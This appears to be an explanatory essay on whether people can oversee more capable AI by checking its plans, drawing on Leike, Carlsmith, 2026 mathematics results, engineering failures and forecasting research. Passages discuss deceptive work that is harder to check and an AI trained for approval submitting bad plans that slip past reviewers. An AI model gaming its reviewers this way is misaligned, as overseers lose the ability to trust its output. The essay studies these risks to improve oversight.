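For now, a verdict from a debate should change the council's mind only slightly. Suppose the council thinks the flood defence is 20 percent likely to be good. If a judge as accurate as Carro's participants, and equally accurate on good and bad plans, sides with the plan, the council should raise its estimate to about 25 percent. A favourable weighted vote of three should raise it to 32 percent. Engineers with weeks to study the arguments would probably do much better than volunteers with a few minutes. But one favourable verdict could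 justify moving from 20 to 99 percent only if the procedure were right 99.7 percent of the time. The council would probably gain more from the objections than from the verdict, since an engineer can test a claim about sand in the joints whoever wins the debate.

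## Where checking a plan is easier than making one, and where it is not

An engineer who could not have designed the flood defence can still test a claim about sand in its joints. If most work is like this, judging a plan takes less skill than producing one, so people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, who has worked on AI alignment at OpenAI and then Anthropic, has made the best-known case for this view. Critics reply that flawed arguments convince people too easily.

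### Why checking might be easier

Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, gives examples from many fields where checking is easier than making or doing. Football fans can tell who is winning, though few could play for the team. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build either. Companies judge their employees in a small fraction of the time the work takes. Most computer scientists also believe, though nobody has proved it, that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly even though their answers can be verified quickly.

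His main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet separate committees reached the same decision on 77 percent of papers. Much of that agreement could be chance, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of them would agree 62.5 percent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so 77 percent is only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Committees can also agree on a wrong decision.

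Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would face this difficulty too. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again.

AI assistance should make checking even easier. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a large program written by an AI. People are bad at finding bugs, but if a second AI points out the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, they can check that the bug is real. In an experiment on summaries, AI-written critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws.

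### Why it might not be

Leike accepts that there are exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Shoppers can't tell what a food supplement contains without laboratory equipment, and many supplements don't contain what their labels claim. He also accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check, and that checking may be harder without results from the real world. Reviewers who suspect that an AI-written program is dangerous can't simply run it to find out. Writing the program again might take them less time than finding a hidden flaw in it.

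John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the everyday examples are misleading because people mostly buy and delegate things they can check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops, which anyone can do, although no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Someone who thinks checking is easier can answer that the overseer doesn't have to judge every program and can send back any that isn't clear. This works if the author can supply a clearer version. Otherwise, the overseer may refuse a good program, much as an overseer following the foresight rule refuses good plans that nobody can follow.

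How hard a plan is to check also depends on how thorough the check must be. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because reviewers can miss some errors and still be useful. If a single missed error in a design could flood a city, checking the design might take more work than making it.

Critics also worry about how an AI chooses which plan to submit. Suppose reviewers approve every good plan and reject 99.9 percent of bad ones. An AI considers ten good plans and 100,000 bad ones, then submits one at random from the ten good and 100 bad plans that reviewers would approve. The submitted plan has only about a 9 percent chance of being good. Training that rewards only approval gives the AI no reason to prefer the good plans in that group, although it may still try to make good plans, as people usually do.

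In cryptography, good work can be hard to recognise because it is much easier to confirm a flaw that someone has found than to confirm that no flaw exists. Experts have spent decades learning how to attack ciphers, and they still have no proof that AES, a standard method of encryption, is secure. But when someone finds a practical way to break a cipher, others can confirm it by using it to decrypt a message.

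Leike falls back on a weaker claim that uses this difference. He says that people with AI assistance can evaluate research more easily than similarly capable AI systems can produce it, not that unaided people can recognise every bad plan. In the talk, he hopes to obtain alignment research that has no flaws people could confirm if an assistant pointed them out. That would be very useful, but the assistant has to find the flaws first, and if it reports none, it may have missed them.

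Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is more optimistic about alignment than ever, but reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after research that took up much of 2025. He thinks automated researchers can still do a great deal where people know how to measure progress. In one case Anthropic describes, AI agents looked for ways to reduce misbehaviour such as deception in AI models. Their best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

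A reader commenting on Leike's essay objects that measurable research is also full of fuzzy judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report. People therefore can't separate out the fuzzy part and check only that. Many of these choices hardly matter, but a reviewer may not know in advance which ones do.

### Mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In his best arrangement, which came from a square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ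 can be 0.014.

The disproof extends Erdős's own method. A good arrangement has many shifts of length one that take most of its points to other points in the arrangement, since each of these shifts gives many pairs of points exactly one unit apart. Erdős used complex numbers with whole-number coordinates. The AI used larger number systems that contain many more suitable shifts, and relied on theorems that specialists already knew to show that these systems exist.

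Nine mathematicians published a checked and simplified proof, with comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Bloom explains in the paper why people had missed the proof. To find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something most experts believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory. Even someone who started on this approach might have decided it could never work.

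A reviewer who saw only a proposal to look there would have had good reasons to reject it, but the finished proof convinced people who had expected the opposite result. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation. This fits the pattern in the studies of peer review, where new ideas did better once they came with results.

Checking the proof required expertise. Gowers, a Fields Medalist, writes that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew that field. The checkers had to understand the theorems, but they didn't need an earlier disproof of the same kind for comparison.

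Gowers also suggests a rough measure of how hard a proof is to find. Let *k* be the length, in binary digits, of the hints an expert would need, and let *t* be the time the expert would then take to work out the proof. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers takes the difficulty to be something like 2ᵏ + *t*. Hints of 20 digits would mean about a million possibilities. A person checking the finished proof avoids this search because the proof already contains the information in the hints. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needed fairly short hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample".

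A second result, from July 2026, was much easier to check. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, nearby inputs always give different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture was that any two inputs would then give different outputs, however far apart. With help from Anthropic's model Claude Fable, mathematicians found a map of three variables for which this is false.

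Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). The third output, for example, is

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

For the first input this is 0, and for the second it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Checking the other outputs and the determinant takes only a little more algebra. Finding the map was much harder. More than a thousand terms have to cancel to keep the determinant constant, and Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the counterexample using the proof-checking program Isabelle, and others published computer checks on the day of the announcement. People could therefore check a map they had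 failed to find for decades, but Yudkowsky doubts they could safely check a drastic plan from a highly capable AI.

An attempt to prove the same conjecture suggests that careful checking can still miss a flaw. In 2004 the mathematician Mel Hochster announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the two-variable case. At least five incorrect proofs had already been published, so Hochster had spent about a hundred hours checking every detail, according to the announcement, *lectures on Jacobian conjecture* (Agol, 2004). He concluded, "It is correct." But the proof had a flaw, according to a comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, and Tao wrote in 2026 that the two-variable case was still open.

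An expert spent a hundred hours on a long argument without settling whether it was correct, but a short calculation was enough to check the counterexample. How easily a claim can be checked therefore depends at least as much on the form of the evidence as on the field. An overseer can ask an AI to write a long proof in a form that a computer can check, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means.

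Confirming that a proof is correct does not establish how important it is. Bloom asks whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better and answers "a moderated yes". Quanta Magazine reports that people substantially improved on the AI's result within weeks.

### Engineering

Engineers can check mathematically that a beam will hold a load or that a program meets its specification. These checks can be nearly as conclusive as a proof, but they depend on a description of the world that may be wrong.

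The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, had tried to store a number too large for the space available. The number could not have grown that large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The engineers had left the new flight path out of the specification, so even a proof that the software met the specification would not have revealed the problem.

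A simulation shows what follows from its equations and inputs. Engineers can test the equations by building a small model in a wave tank, but some effects don't shrink with the model. If they scale the waves correctly, the friction will be slightly wrong. They can't simply shrink the sand either, because very fine grains stick together. A tank test might therefore give good evidence about how a flood defence would reflect waves but poor evidence about whether its joints would jam.

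### Laboratory science

Experiments can check ideas that nobody would have believed beforehand. Carlsmith says people have been fairly good at judging work in physics and biology because they can keep comparing ideas with new data and can check the mathematics. Judgement is less reliable where one of these checks is missing. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

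People can also misread a repeatable experimental result. Suppose two laboratories measure how quickly a chemical signal disappears from the gap between nerve cells and get different figures. One method may record how fast the chemical drifts out of the gap, and the other how fast the cells take it back up. Repeating either experiment would confirm its figure without revealing that the methods measure different things. Someone has to think of that explanation before further experiments can test it.

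Other questions take too long to answer. Leike discusses a scenario from research on getting AI systems to tell people everything they know. In it, an AI predicts in detail how a drug will affect the body but can't explain why. Doctors could test the drug in people, but a trial wouldn't detect side effects that develop very slowly. People with AI assistance would then be no better at judging drugs than the AI is at designing them.

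Experiments are also better at showing whether a result is true than whether it is useful. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on automating research, argues that every field has this problem. In AI research, it is easy to see that a line on a graph went up, but harder to tell whether the line measures something important. The essay concludes that most of AI safety research is no harder to evaluate than other work. The exception is the last step, judging whether the research will make a highly capable AI safe. An overseer has to make that judgment before approving such a system.

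### Strategy

A strategic plan might involve a company entering a new market, or a city moving homes inland instead of defending its harbour. The decisive evidence usually arrives after the decision, and even then a good result may have been luck. In his 2023 talk, Leike doubted that people have a good way to work out which economic policies are good.

Overseers therefore tend to rely on experienced people. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein set out when this is reasonable. Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick judgements were often right, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experts' mistakes. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with good feedback. Chess players and fire commanders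 can meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts generally can't.

An expert's confidence doesn't show whether the conditions for reliable intuition hold. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, and may not know which are which. An engineer with excellent instincts about breakwaters could feel just as sure about movable structures on the sea bed. Nobody has had feedback on the new part of an unprecedented plan.

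The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how well experts do in such conditions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. On average, these experts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15 percent of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, so a council that needs 99 percent confidence can't get it from judgements like these.

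In Tetlock's later tournaments, some forecasters did much better, often on questions that would be settled within about a year. They received regular scores, the kind of feedback Kahneman and Klein thought necessary. All these studies tested forecasts of events rather than reviews of plans, and reviewers, unlike forecasters, can ask a proposer for details or changes. Still, the council has to judge decades of storms and spending, which is much closer to the conditions in which experts did badly.

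AI reviewers don't remove this difficulty. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' rankings of business models with those of human experts, using 60 business models written by AI in one study and 60 from a competition in another. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings that tended to resemble the experts'. This could save a company time and money, but the paper compared the AI rankings with expert opinion, not profits, so its results can't show that AI picks better strategies.

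AI systems may also be improving less at this kind of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. An overseer may therefore receive plans with excellent calculations and a much weaker strategy, and shouldn't take the calculations as evidence that the strategy is sound.

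### When novelty matters less

Carlsmith's distinction between empirical and conceptual research can help compare these cases. People can check empirical research against data. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, and people can only think and argue. His examples of conceptual research are philosophy, some political debate and predictions about the future. People have made progress on such questions, but they disagree about them widely and persistently.

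For Carlsmith, whether research is conceptual depends on how people can check it, not on how much imagination it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because others could check its mathematics and its predictions. A prediction about the next fifty years does count, even though the answer will eventually be known, because the overseer can't wait for it. Some early worries about deceptive AI stopped being conceptual once researchers had systems capable enough to test.

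Novelty therefore matters less when a plan can be checked without relying on familiarity. An overseer can ask whether competent people who had never seen anything like the plan, and who expected it to fail, would still have to accept the result of the check. They would have to accept the Jacobian counterexample and the result of a well-run experiment, though they could still argue about what the experiment meant. They could reasonably keep doubting a fifty-year strategy, because the only available check is their own sense of what usually works.

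Many plans contain both kinds of claim. Suppose the AI gives the council a computer-checked proof that the program controlling the flood defence will have every structure in position within ten minutes of a warning, as long as the waves around the structures stay below two metres. The engineers can accept this without a precedent. But the proof doesn't show that the waves will stay below two metres, and the engineers' experience comes from harbours without such structures. They think it 90 percent likely that the waves will stay below that height, and checking the proof again won't raise that figure.

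The council could ask for a proof that assumes less. If the engineers are 99.5 percent sure that the waves will stay below four metres, a proof that covers waves up to that height would be much more useful. The AI might have to specify stronger motors, which would cost the city more, but the city would no longer need to settle the argument about two metres. The engineers could also study the waves in a tank, or in a pilot with a few structures, and replace some of their judgement with measurements.

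A formal proof also makes the council's work easier by forcing the AI to state every assumption the proof uses. Engineers can then ask whether the sensors will survive a storm, the power will stay on and the warning will come in time. The proof would still cover only the movement of the structures, so the council would need separate evidence that thirty of them, all in position, would keep a surge out of the harbour.
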